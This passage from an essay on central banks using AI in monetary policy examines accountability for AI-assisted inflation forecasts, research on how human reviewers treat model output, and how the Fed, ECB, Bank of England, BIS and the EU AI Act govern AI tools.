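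The Fed is also explaining less than it used to. In June its new chair, Warsh, didn't submit an interest rate projection (Saphir, 2026, *Fed chief Warsh skips rate-path ‘dot,’ launches communications review*). He announced that one of the eight meetings in 2027 would probably have neither a rate vote nor a policy statement, and that he expected two such meetings in 2028 (Warsh, 2026, *Transcript of Chairman Warsh’s Press Conference Opening Statement*). He wants more data before each vote and more time for strategy.

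Several former Fed officials told the New York Times that fewer votes combined with less explanation could leave markets uninformed, according to Raw Story's *Silence by Trump’s Fed chief risks rattling markets* (2026). One of them, William English, said, "The longer the gap, the more communication does matter." If Fed staff also come to rely on AI to find the inflation trend, as Warsh hopes, the Fed's reasoning will become harder to follow while the public gets fewer chances to hear it.

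### Influence without authority

Votes, statements and hearings mostly concern the final decision, but Mustacchi (2026) argues in *When central banks use AI, who is accountable?* that accountability has to start earlier. A committee can weigh only the evidence that reaches it. If a system influences which trends, scenarios or risks staff treat as relevant, it influences the reasoning that follows, even though it has no authority and only people vote. The committee's formal responsibility stays clear, but it becomes harder to tell whose judgement produced the conclusion, because the output has passed through several teams.

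A small influence may be enough to change a decision. In the Bank of England's February vote, the hold would have been a cut if one member had read the inflation outlook a little differently.

Mustacchi argues that when AI plays a material part in an analysis, a central bank should be able to reconstruct what the system produced, who reviewed it, what limitations they identified, whether anyone questioned or overrode the result, and who took responsibility for using it. The bank wouldn't have to publish every model or output.

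The argument seems right, but Mustacchi doesn't define "material". The essay treats classifying data as less consequential than forecasting. That is usually true, but an unnoticed update to a text classifier can take a quarter off the reported share of firms raising prices, as in the earlier example. A better rule would depend on the AI's effect instead of its task. Staff could keep a record whenever removing the AI's contribution would move a published forecast by 0.1 percentage points or change a sentence in the committee's briefing.

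### A record of one forecast revision

Here is an invented record for a forecast of core inflation in the second quarter of next year. The previous projection, from September, was 2.0%.

| Question | Entry |
|---|---|
| What did staff expect before they saw the model's result? | 2.1%, because of new wage figures (saved 27 November) |
| What did the system produce? | The forest's run of 28 November gave a median of 2.4% and a range of 2.2% to 2.6% |
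| Who reviewed it? | A wage specialist and an economist who didn't build the model |
| What limitations did they find? | The wage indicator included a one-off bonus in one large country |
| Did anyone question or override it? | Yes. Without the bonus, the median was 2.3% and the range 2.1% to 2.5%. Staff moved their own figure only halfway, to 2.2%, because companies they had called planned smaller price rises |
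| Who took responsibility? | The head of forecasting, by name, on 1 December |
| What did the committee hear? | The projection is 2.2%, with upside risk. Half of the revision since September comes from the forest |
| What happened? (added in July) | 2.3% |

A member of the European Parliament might ask why the projection had risen. With this record, the ECB's president could answer that 0.1 points came from the wage data and 0.1 from a model, and that staff had corrected the model for a bonus payment and then discounted it further. Without it, the member might hear only that wages were growing faster.

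Staff can use the last row to score each step. Their own figure would have missed by 0.2 points and the forest's first run by 0.1. The corrected run had no error, and the published projection missed by 0.1. Correcting the wage figure therefore improved the projection, but discounting the forest made it worse. One quarter is very little evidence, but after some years staff could see which kinds of correction tend to work.

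Each entry in the record needs a date, because people can easily come up with a reason for a decision afterwards. If the system was an LLM, the record should include the prompt, model version and replies.

### What the promise of human control covers

In his November 2026 speech on three AI scenarios, Warsh said, "Humans are the designers and the builders, and humans must be the deciders." Stan (2026) notes in *Kevin Warsh says Fed staff are modelling AI from boom to slowdown* that Warsh did not comment on interest rates in the speech. His remark is a general principle and gives little indication of how the Fed will treat an AI forecast.

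In the speech *Artificial intelligence*, ECB Executive Board member Cipollone (2024) called for humans to remain "firmly in control", partly so that the ECB can answer for its decisions. Cipollone also warned that relying too much on AI could encourage groupthink, and said that the ECB's rate-setters need to compare alternative interpretations of the economy more, not less.

Mustacchi asks what people are supposed to control. Central banks can easily promise that a committee will vote, but they have more trouble ensuring that the staff who review a forecast can recognise a bad one and will say so.

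### How reviewers treat a model's forecast

Experiments show that people sometimes reject good forecasts and sometimes accept bad ones. In a 2015 study of the first mistake, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey had people predict students' success in business school from their application data, then choose whether to bet on their own predictions or a statistical model's. About two thirds of those who hadn't seen the model's predictions bet on the model. Only about a quarter of those who had seen its predictions, including its mistakes, did so, even though the model was more accurate than they were.

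People were more willing to use a model when they could adjust its forecast, even slightly, according to the review *Forecasting* (2020). The review also cites an experiment in which people preferred forecasts they believed came from a human, although the forecasts were identical.

Other experiments found a preference for algorithms. *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020) summarises a series by Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore. In the first, 202 people guessed a person's weight from a photograph, then received advice and could revise their guess. They moved on average 45% of the way towards the advice if they thought it came from an algorithm, and 30% if they thought it came from other people. The preference also appeared when 215 people forecast the popularity of songs. When the team showed another of the experiments to 119 researchers in decision-making, the researchers wrongly expected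 the opposite result.

The preference for algorithms weakened when 403 people chose between an algorithm's estimate and their own, which is closer to the choice a central bank economist faces. In a further experiment, national security professionals who regularly made forecasts relied on the algorithm less than laypeople and were less accurate as a result. Overconfidence may be part of the reason. In *Knowing About Knowing* (2023), an experiment with 249 people, those who overrated their own performance relied too little on AI advice.

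*Reputational Algorithm Aversion* (2024) offers another explanation, that people reject an algorithm to protect their careers. In its mathematical model, skilled workers have information the algorithm lacks and should sometimes override it, while unskilled workers never should. If only skilled workers overrode it, an employer would know that anyone who did was skilled. Unskilled workers therefore override it too, to appear skilled, and the forecasts get worse. A decision record that lists overrides by name could encourage this unless the bank also scores how each override turned out.

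Reviewers can also make the mistake of accepting a bad answer. In a 1999 study by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, students monitored gauges in a simulated flight, some with a computer that usually alerted them to problems. When the computer missed a problem, those students caught it 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without a computer. In a 2023 experiment, researchers gave management consultants a business problem designed to mislead GPT-4. Consultants who could use GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to find the right answer than those who worked without it. Newer models make fewer such mistakes, which may lead reviewers to check their work less closely.

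These studies suggest that the mistake depends partly on the task. An economist who compares the forest's forecast of 2.4% with their own 2.1% may give the forest too little weight. Someone approving an LLM's thousandth survey label, or its tenth summary after nine good ones, is more likely to miss an error. This is an inference, since none of the experiments tested central bank economists.

The closest evidence from working forecasters comes from businesses. For a 2009 study, Robert Fildes, Paul Goodwin and colleagues collected more than 60,000 sales forecasts from four companies, where staff had adjusted many of the statistical forecasts by hand. In three of the companies, the adjustments improved accuracy on average. Large adjustments helped most, probably because staff had a definite reason for them, while small ones often reduced accuracy. A central bank could therefore ask for a written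 reason even for a 0.1-point change to a forecast. Human review seems to work best against large errors. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) notes that people don't always choose the best model but are often good at avoiding the worst.

### How much weight the forest deserves

Relying on a model "too much" or "too little" means something only if there is a right amount. Suppose staff average their own forecast with the forest's. If *σ<sub>s</sub>* and *σ<sub>f</sub>* are the typical errors of the staff and the forest, *ρ* is the correlation between those errors, and neither forecast is systematically too high or too low, the weight on the forest that minimises the squared error is

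$$w=\frac{\sigma_s^2-\rho\,\sigma_s\sigma_f}{\sigma_s^2+\sigma_f^2-2\rho\,\sigma_s\sigma_f}$$

The ECB's twenty-year test gives the typical errors for core inflation but not the correlation, so the table shows the best weight for two assumed correlations.

| Months ahead | Staff error | Forest error | Best weight if *ρ* = 0.8 | Best weight if *ρ* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 62% | 55% |
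| 6 | 0.38 | 0.36 | 63% | 55% |
| 9 | 0.58 | 0.64 | 26% | 40% |
| 12 | 0.68 | 0.82 | 7% | 32% |

If staff always moved halfway towards the forest, with a correlation of 0.8, their typical error at three months would fall from 0.22 to about 0.20 points. At twelve months it would rise from 0.68 to about 0.71, so they would do better to ignore the forest. These weights are rough, because the typical errors are rounded and the forest had the advantage of revised data. Still, no single instruction to trust or distrust the model would be right at every horizon.

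### Keeping the skill to disagree

Arce and colleagues suggest that flexible models may reduce the need for expert judgement. This is reasonable where an economist adds the same 0.2 points every quarter to correct a linear equation, because a model that captures the missing effect makes the adjustment unnecessary. But economists also learn from making such adjustments, and what they learn helps them notice when the new model is wrong.

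Medicine offers some evidence that people can lose a skill this way. A 2025 study followed doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find precancerous growths during colonoscopies. In procedures done without AI, the doctors found a growth in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The study compared two periods and wasn't a randomised trial, so other changes may have contributed to the fall.

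Forecasters may notice a loss of skill later than doctors would, because they see few outcomes. If the random forest model goes badly wrong in one quarter out of twenty, a reviewer who stays five years will see this about once. Staff could practise on old episodes. A manager might give them the data as they stood in late 2021, along with several forecasts from the model, some of them deliberately faulty, and count how many of the faults they catch.

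A bank can also maintain the skill by having staff write their own forecast before they see the forest's, which they must do for the record anyway. Bernanke's review recommends that the Bank of England let employees earn promotion by building expertise in one subject, instead of having to change fields. A wage specialist with ten years' experience is much more likely than a recent hire to spot the bonus payment in the invented record.

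### Committees have always relied on opaque models

Monetary policy committees relied on models they couldn't rebuild long before they had machine learning. The Bank of England has used a large economic model called COMPASS, along with a set of supporting models, since autumn 2011. According to *The BoE's forecasting platform* (2013), the committee's own judgement was "paramount" when it agreed its forecasts. Few members could have reproduced the models' results, but they were still responsible for the decision.

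Human judgement can be opaque too, and Bernanke thought the Bank's habit of using it to "paper over problems with the models" might delay its recognition of changes in the economy. In this respect, a random forest whose runs staff have logged is easier to audit than a number that an experienced economist adjusted without writing down why.

This objection is largely right about the forest, because the bank can save and rerun every version. Bernanke also recommended splitting past forecast errors into parts due to judgement, outside assumptions and other causes. *Learning from forecast errors*, by Abiry, Hurley and colleagues, describes the new method the Bank of England has since developed to evaluate its forecasts. A bank that did this with its AI models, judgement and older equations would hold all three to the same standard.

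But poor records don't prove that the judgement was poor. *Forecasting for monetary policy* (2025) finds that the Bank's inflation forecasts, which include judgement, were accurate relative to common benchmarks despite the large errors of recent years. Replacing judgement with a model because the model is easier to audit could therefore make the forecasts worse.

The comparison with older models is weaker for a commercial LLM. Few committee members understood COMPASS in detail, but the Bank employed people who did, and in 2013 it published detailed documentation and invited comments. No one at a central bank can explain how a supplier's LLM weighted the sentences in its input, even by asking the LLM. Mustacchi's concern that responsibility becomes hard to locate applies most strongly here, even when the LLM only selects news stories for a briefing.

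A person has to answer for a decision, even if staff can rerun the model behind it exactly. Politicians will ask whether the committee should have believed the forecast. Central banks could help them ask better questions by publishing the decision records after a delay, as the Fed does with its transcripts. The Fed's five-year delay seems too long for these records, because many of the people involved will have left. After about a year, outsiders could compare a short-term forecast with the outcome, and most of the people who signed the record would still be at the bank to explain it.

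## Governance frameworks for AI in central banks

Central banks are now writing rules for AI, mostly by adapting their existing rules for data, software and suppliers. The new rules usually cover the whole institution, from banknote printing to the help desk, and are better suited to dealing with leaked documents than with wrong inflation forecasts. Keeping a record of each forecast revision helps only if staff are required to do it.

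### The BIS report by central banks of the Americas

The central banks of Brazil, Canada, Chile, Colombia, Mexico, Peru and the United States produced the most detailed recommendations, which the BIS published in January 2025. The group sorts the risks of AI into eight categories:

| Category | Examples |
|---|---|
| Strategic | Using AI without a clear plan, in ways that damage the bank's reputation |
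| Operational | Untrained staff, poor control of data, unclear copyright |
| Information security, privacy and cyber security | Confidential text in prompts, attacks through hidden instructions |
| Information technology | A tool for reading documents that can also delete them |
| Third party | Dependence on one or a few suppliers |
| AI model | Inaccurate results, invented patterns, answers that vary from run to run |
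| Environmental, ethical and social | Energy use, discriminatory results |
| Reputational | Press attention after any of the above |

The model category includes the failures that matter most for a forecast, as well as output that looks so authoritative that people stop checking it. It does not include lookahead bias.

To manage these risks, the group recommends the three lines of defence, a division of duties already common in finance. The people who use a tool form the first line and are responsible for its risks. The second line sets the standards and challenges the users' assessments. The third line, internal audit, checks both independently. In a forecasting department, the economists who run a random forest might check it every month and record any problems. A model risk unit under a different director would decide how large an error triggers a review. Once a year, auditors would pick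 two old forecasts and ask the economists to reproduce them.

Second-line review of AI models works only if the reviewers know enough to disagree with the developers. A risk manager trained in IT security can check who has access to the model, but may not notice that a wage indicator includes a one-off bonus. In a small central bank, everyone who understands the method may work in the team that built it.

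The group also recommends ten actions:

1. Set up a senior AI committee with members from several departments, or give the job to an existing committee.
2. Agree on principles for responsible use, drawing on international standards.
3. Write a framework for assessing AI projects, and update existing guidance to match.
4. Keep an inventory of AI tools.
5. Map which processes could benefit from AI, and who uses the tools or supplies the data.
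6. Assess the risks and controls of each tool before testing starts or the tool goes live.
7. Monitor tools regularly for changes in the data, performance, bias and compliance.
8. Report anomalies and incidents to the committee.
9. Train staff, with both basic and specialist courses.
10. Review the framework regularly.

The group describes these actions as useful to central banks that have adopted AI, but gives no figures on the errors the actions prevented. Only the seventh action deals directly with whether a model keeps producing good forecasts.

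The group's method for rating projects is also a poor fit for monetary policy, because it rates them by the sensitivity of the information that the model is trained on, reads and produces. A random forest trained mostly on published statistics would get a low rating on its inputs, even if its forecasts helped to decide an interest rate. The group does advise starting with processes that aren't critical, which would count against using AI in forecasting early on, but a bank that applied both tests would have to decide which takes priority. A better test for a forecasting tool would be how much the committee's briefing would change without it.

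### Can central banks extend the rules they already have?

The group "did not identify any entirely new approaches to managing AI risks" and advises central banks to adapt their existing frameworks. There is a good case for this, because those frameworks already have staff, budgets and auditors, and some of the problems are familiar. A supplier that retires a language model creates much the same problem as one that stops supporting payroll software, and the remedy is a contract with a notice period and a plan for switching. Before any program can use a database, staff need to know how sensitive the data are and who may see them. A separate regime for AI could also leave two departments each assuming that the other had checked a tool.

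The SEACEN Centre puts more weight on change than the BIS group, which also expects substantial updates. The SEACEN report argues that AI requires central banks to rethink their processes, risk management and policy frameworks as well as adopt new tools.

Risk frameworks are mostly built around events such as outages, leaks and fines, so they can miss a persistent forecast error. Forecasts miss in most quarters, and nobody files an incident report when one is off by half a point. Suppose a fault makes every six-month forecast of core inflation 0.3 points too low. In the ECB's twenty-year test, the staff's typical error at that horizon was 0.38 points, and the fault would raise it to about 0.48. Even if the errors were independent, it would take about 13 quarters of outcomes to have an 80% chance of detecting the fault at the usual significance level. A bank that waited for someone to report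 a problem could use the faulty model for more than three years.

Central bank economists already look for faults in their forecasts by comparing projections with outcomes, and the Bank of England has recently developed a new method for doing so. The BIS group's claim that existing frameworks are enough therefore holds up fairly well if those frameworks include forecast evaluation. But the group mostly means risk management and information security, and refers to standards such as ISO 31000 and the American NIST framework for AI. A central bank that followed its advice literally could make risk managers or security staff, instead of economists, responsible for overseeing its AI forecasts.

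### What the other BIS reports add

Araujo and colleagues report that, in a late-2024 survey by the BIS's committee on central bank statistics, only about a third of central banks had a policy on the use of AI. Another third were writing one, and the rest had none. Only three of the 60 banks had published theirs, so outsiders can rarely check whether a bank follows its own rules.

Individual departments ran about two thirds of the AI projects, and 39% of the banks had a central structure for governing AI. Araujo and colleagues see advantages in departmental projects because the tools fit users' needs and arrive sooner. But departments may not hear about each other's mistakes. For example, if the statistics department finds that a new model version labels data differently, economists who use the same model for a news index need to know that day.

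The survey also found that about half of the central banks in emerging economies expected to spend at least 5% of their budgets on AI within three years, compared with less than a quarter of those in advanced economies. Yet about half of the emerging-economy banks had no AI guidelines, while most advanced-economy banks had at least started to write some. These answers are now two years old. The committee returned to the subject in October 2026 with Cova's report on how ready central banks are for AI.

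The BIS's October 2025 report to the G20 lists data governance, skills and computing infrastructure as the main challenges. Its central lesson is that central banks should work together and share their experience, because this spreads the cost. Testing language models is a good task to share, since the fake date test, for example, gives much the same result for every bank that uses the same model. A small central bank could also borrow an economist from another one to review its random forest model.

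If cooperation leads central banks to use the same tools, they will share the same errors. Exchanging test results and reviewers instead avoids most of this risk.

None of these reports is binding. The BIS group presents its ten actions as ones central banks "may want to undertake", the statistics committee describes what its members do, and the G20 report gives examples and lessons.

### The Fed's rules

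The AI in Government Act of 2020 and the White House budget office's memorandum M-25-21 require the Fed to submit a compliance plan every two years (Federal Reserve Board, *Super Intelligence (SI) Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum*, 2026) and to publish a list of its AI uses at least once a year (Federal Reserve Board, *AI Use Case Inventory*, 2026). The Fed adopted the new federal name for AI on 30 October 2026, and its chief AI officer became its Chief Super Intelligence Officer (Federal Reserve Board, 2026).

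The Fed's AI policy itself is on its internal website. The Federal Reserve Board's *Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum M-25-21* (2025) describes how it works:

1. Staff who use AI in their work submit each use to a central AI team.
2. The team checks whether the policy permits it.
3. The team then asks whether the use is only an experiment. If it isn't, its output could be the main basis for a decision.
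4. The team compares the use with the budget office's list of purposes presumed to be "high-impact", and with the definition of that term.
5. A high-impact use needs the chief AI officer's explicit approval and an assessment of its data, its testing and its possible harm to civil rights, civil liberties, safety or privacy.

Fed staff validate a model and review its code before it moves from a pilot to regular use, and experts evaluate AI results before anyone uses them. The Fed also plans to use AI agents to check the output of other AI systems for errors and invented content. It can shut down a tool if staff break the rules.

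The Federal Reserve Board's *AI Use Case Inventory 2025* shows how these rules treat a forecasting model. The Division of Monetary Affairs, which advises the rate-setting committee, has used the model since September 2019. The model combines several methods to estimate the probability of an unspecified economic event in the next twelve months. The Fed rates it as not high-impact.

That is probably the right answer under the budget office's definition, which mainly concerns harm to people's rights and safety. A probability in a briefing doesn't deny anyone a loan or a benefit, and the committee would never treat it as the main basis for a vote. But as a result, the Fed's most demanding checks don't apply to a tool whose errors could affect the whole economy.

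### The ECB and the EU AI Act

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, which came into force on 1 August 2024 and takes effect in stages, applies to the ECB and other EU institutions when they develop or use AI. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees privacy in those institutions, can fine them up to €750,000 for most violations. The Act also covers national central banks such as the Bundesbank.

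The Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, which it lists by purpose. The list includes tools that screen job applicants, assess people's creditworthiness or help the police, but not tools for economic forecasting. Software that sorted job applications at the ECB would therefore face much stricter rules than the forest model that informs interest rates for some 350 million people. This makes sense for a law about individual rights, because a job applicant can't easily challenge a rejection by software, while the ECB's president has to explain rate decisions in public.

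Under the EU AI Act, a central bank that publishes AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose that AI generated it, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. The ECB would have to label an AI-generated summary for mortgage borrowers if it went online automatically, but not if staff had checked it and the bank took editorial responsibility. The rule doesn't apply when staff use an LLM only to score a speech that a person wrote, as the Bundesbank does with MILA.

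The ECB's position on AI in monetary policy is still mainly a commitment to keep people in control, which Cipollone set out in 2024. This goes further than the EU AI Act, which wouldn't stop the ECB from giving a forecasting model more weight than its staff.

### The Bank of England's principles

The Bank of England, which is outside the EU's rules, has its own AI principles, which James Benford, then its chief data officer, presented in a September 2024 speech. Under these principles, AI should be targeted, reliable, understood, secure, tested, ethical and durable (TRUSTED). "Understood" and "tested" are the right aims for a forecasting model, but staff would still have to decide how well they need to understand it and which data make a fair test.

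The Bank of England is more specific about how commercial banks should manage their models than about how it manages its own. Since May 2024 it has expected large commercial banks that use their own models to calculate capital requirements to keep an inventory of models, rank them by risk and have independent staff validate them. In April 2024, Bernanke criticised the Bank's own outdated software and poorly maintained models.

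### Model risk guidance for American banks

In April 2011, the Fed and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, issued guidance on model risk known as SR 11-7. Model risk is the risk of losses or bad decisions caused by a model that is wrong or misused. To limit it, the agencies asked commercial banks to have models validated by people who hadn't built them and had the standing to challenge the developers.

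Under the guidance, reviewers validated a model by examining its design and data, monitoring it in use and against alternatives, and comparing its forecasts with what happened. For a forest model of inflation, this would mean asking why building permits rank so high among its predictors, running a simple linear model alongside it, and checking the accuracy of its forecasts every quarter. Economists at the ECB have done much of this work in their published studies, but a bank that adopted the guidance would have to do it on a schedule.

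On 17 April 2026, the Fed, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced the old letter on model risk management with the Federal Reserve Board's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance defines a model more narrowly and streamlines what supervisors expect when a commercial bank validates a supplier's model, according to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell. The OCC (2026) expects the guidance to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and says that supervisors won't criticise a bank just for departing from it. KPMG's *Model Risk Management* notes that supervisors can still do so if poor risk management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

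American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026) reports that the new guidance also excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The 2011 letter had no such exclusion, so a cautious bank could apply it to an LLM. The agencies plan to ask for public comment on AI models, according to KPMG. Until they act, American guidance on model risk covers random forests but not generative AI, which most needs testing.

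This guidance is addressed to banking organisations, and the Fed doesn't appear to apply it to its own monetary policy models. Its 2025 AI plan requires some validation but doesn't mention the guidance. The Fed does have experience validating its own models, because a separate team validates the ones it uses to stress-test commercial banks.

There are reasons to govern commercial banks' models and central bank forecasts differently. A commercial bank may make thousands of automatic lending decisions with one model and has a financial incentive to choose a model that understates its risks. A rate-setting committee debates every decision and draws on several models and many economists. However, a wrong interest rate affects everyone, while a commercial bank's shareholders bear most of the losses from its errors. The Fed could adopt the commercial bank rules that suit forecasting, especially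 independent review and regular comparison with outcomes, without applying all of them to its staff forecast.

### Testing the frameworks against seven failures

The table shows how four frameworks deal with the main failures of AI in monetary policy. The last column combines the detailed advice of the 2011 American guidance with the 2026 exclusion of generative AI.

| Failure | BIS governance report | Federal Reserve Board plan | EU AI Act | Guidance for US commercial banks |
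|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structural break | Monitor changes in the data and in performance | Validate before regular use | No rule for forecasting models | Compare forecasts with outcomes |
| Lookahead bias | Know the sources of the training data | Validate before regular use | Developers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training content | LLMs excluded |
| Classification drift | Monitor performance and have experts check results | Expert review before use | No rule | Monitor models in use, but LLMs excluded |
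| Opacity | Use only results that staff can explain | No specific control | No rule for forecasting models | Check that the design makes sense |
| Shared reading errors | No control | No control | Chatbots must make clear that they are AI | No control |
| Supplier change | Negotiate contracts, review terms regularly and plan for interruptions | Keep a list of approved models | Developers must document models for companies that build on them | Validate suppliers' models, but LLMs excluded |
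| Weak human review | Treat results as drafts, have experts check them and train staff | Expert review, with AI agents as an extra check | Label published AI text unless a person reviews it and someone takes responsibility | Have independent people challenge the model |

The four frameworks' most specific controls cover supplier changes, probably because central banks have bought software for decades. But none of the frameworks includes a step to test a new model version against an old set of hand-labelled answers before it scores live data, a check that would catch a sudden shift in a text index.

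Structural breaks also have a specific control, monitoring for "data drift", which checks whether a model's inputs have changed. This can miss a change in the relationship between those inputs and inflation. Suppose inflation has been 1% plus 0.3 times wage growth, and after a break the factor rises to 0.6. If wage growth stays at 3%, monitoring detects no change, but the model still forecasts inflation of 1.9% when it is now 2.8%.

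A monitor that compares forecasts with outcomes would do better. Suppose the typical error is 0.38 points and staff review the model whenever it misses by more than twice that. They would have about a two-in-three chance of catching this break in the first quarter they could score, and would get a false alarm roughly once every five years. They would still have to wait six months for the first outcome of a six-month forecast, and a year for the one-year forecast, which matters more to the committee.

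The frameworks address lookahead bias only through the general principle of validation. This can do harm, because a validation team unaware of the bias would be more confident in approving an LLM that had memorized the outcomes it was tested on. None of the frameworks limits such tests to outcomes published after the model's release.

The frameworks also address opacity only with a general principle. The BIS group advises using only results that staff can explain, which could be read strictly enough to rule out LLMs altogether or loosely enough to allow any forecast that comes with a chart of Shapley values. None of the frameworks includes a check of whether equally accurate models give the same explanation.

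The frameworks name several controls for human review, but none includes a way to measure whether reviewers catch errors. The Fed's plan to add AI agents as checkers should help with slips such as a wrong date. But if the agents run on the same model as the tool they check, they may make the same mistakes. Practice cases with deliberate errors would test both the agents and the staff.

A central bank has no real control over errors that chatbots share in interpreting its announcements, because it doesn't own the software. A committee that works from an inventory of the bank's tools would never discuss the answers popular chatbots give households about the latest rate decision. The bank has to assign the job of monitoring those answers separately, and the communications department seems the natural choice.

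### Evidence on implementation

Evidence that central banks apply their rules is much scarcer than the rules themselves, and the Fed's inventory is the most detailed public example. It shows that Fed economists have used a text-based index of manufacturers' sentiment since July 2022 and one of supply bottlenecks since December 2022. It also shows that between 1,001 and 5,000 people use AI for each of the tasks of drafting documents, summarising reports and writing code, far more than the dozens of employees who experiment with generative AI in the Fed's sandbox.

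The Fed's AI inventory contains little about the quality of its models. It has 26 columns for each use, covering matters such as the supplier, the training data and whether personal information is involved, but none gives a model's accuracy, its version or the date it was last checked. The section on risk management is empty because the Fed reported no uses that affect rights or safety. For the forecasting model in Monetary Affairs, the column that should justify the "not high-impact" rating contains only "n/a". That model had already been running for more than four years when the Fed set up its AI programme in early 2024.

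A central bank could fix much of this by adding five columns: the model version, the last date covered by its training data, the date its forecasts were last compared with outcomes, its error relative to a simple benchmark, and the name of the person who can withdraw the model. Most of these entries would reveal nothing about the next rate decision.

In April 2025 the Fed's Office of Inspector General listed the use of AI among the Board's main challenges in *2025–2026 Major Management Challenges for the Board* (2025). In February 2026 Governor Christopher Waller said that the Fed had built an "innovation practice" for the whole Federal Reserve System to test and introduce new technology more efficiently than its regional banks could on their own, according to PYMNTS's *Federal Reserve Powers Internal Operations With New General-Purpose AI* (2026). This practice is evidence of organisation,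 but it doesn't show whether the tools are accurate or whether reviewers catch mistakes.

The better evidence so far comes from economists' research. ECB staff published the forest model's ranges for 2025 next to the official projections and the outcomes, which is the kind of comparison a good framework would require. But researchers publish when they have time, and they are less likely to write about a model that has started to fail.

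Each year, internal auditors could pick ten AI-assisted numbers from the past year's committee briefings and ask staff to reproduce each one within a week from the saved data, model version and prompts. The bank could publish how many they reproduced. Even if staff reproduced all ten, the failure rate could still be as high as about a quarter, so the auditors would have to repeat the exercise for several years, or check more numbers, to get a meaningful result.
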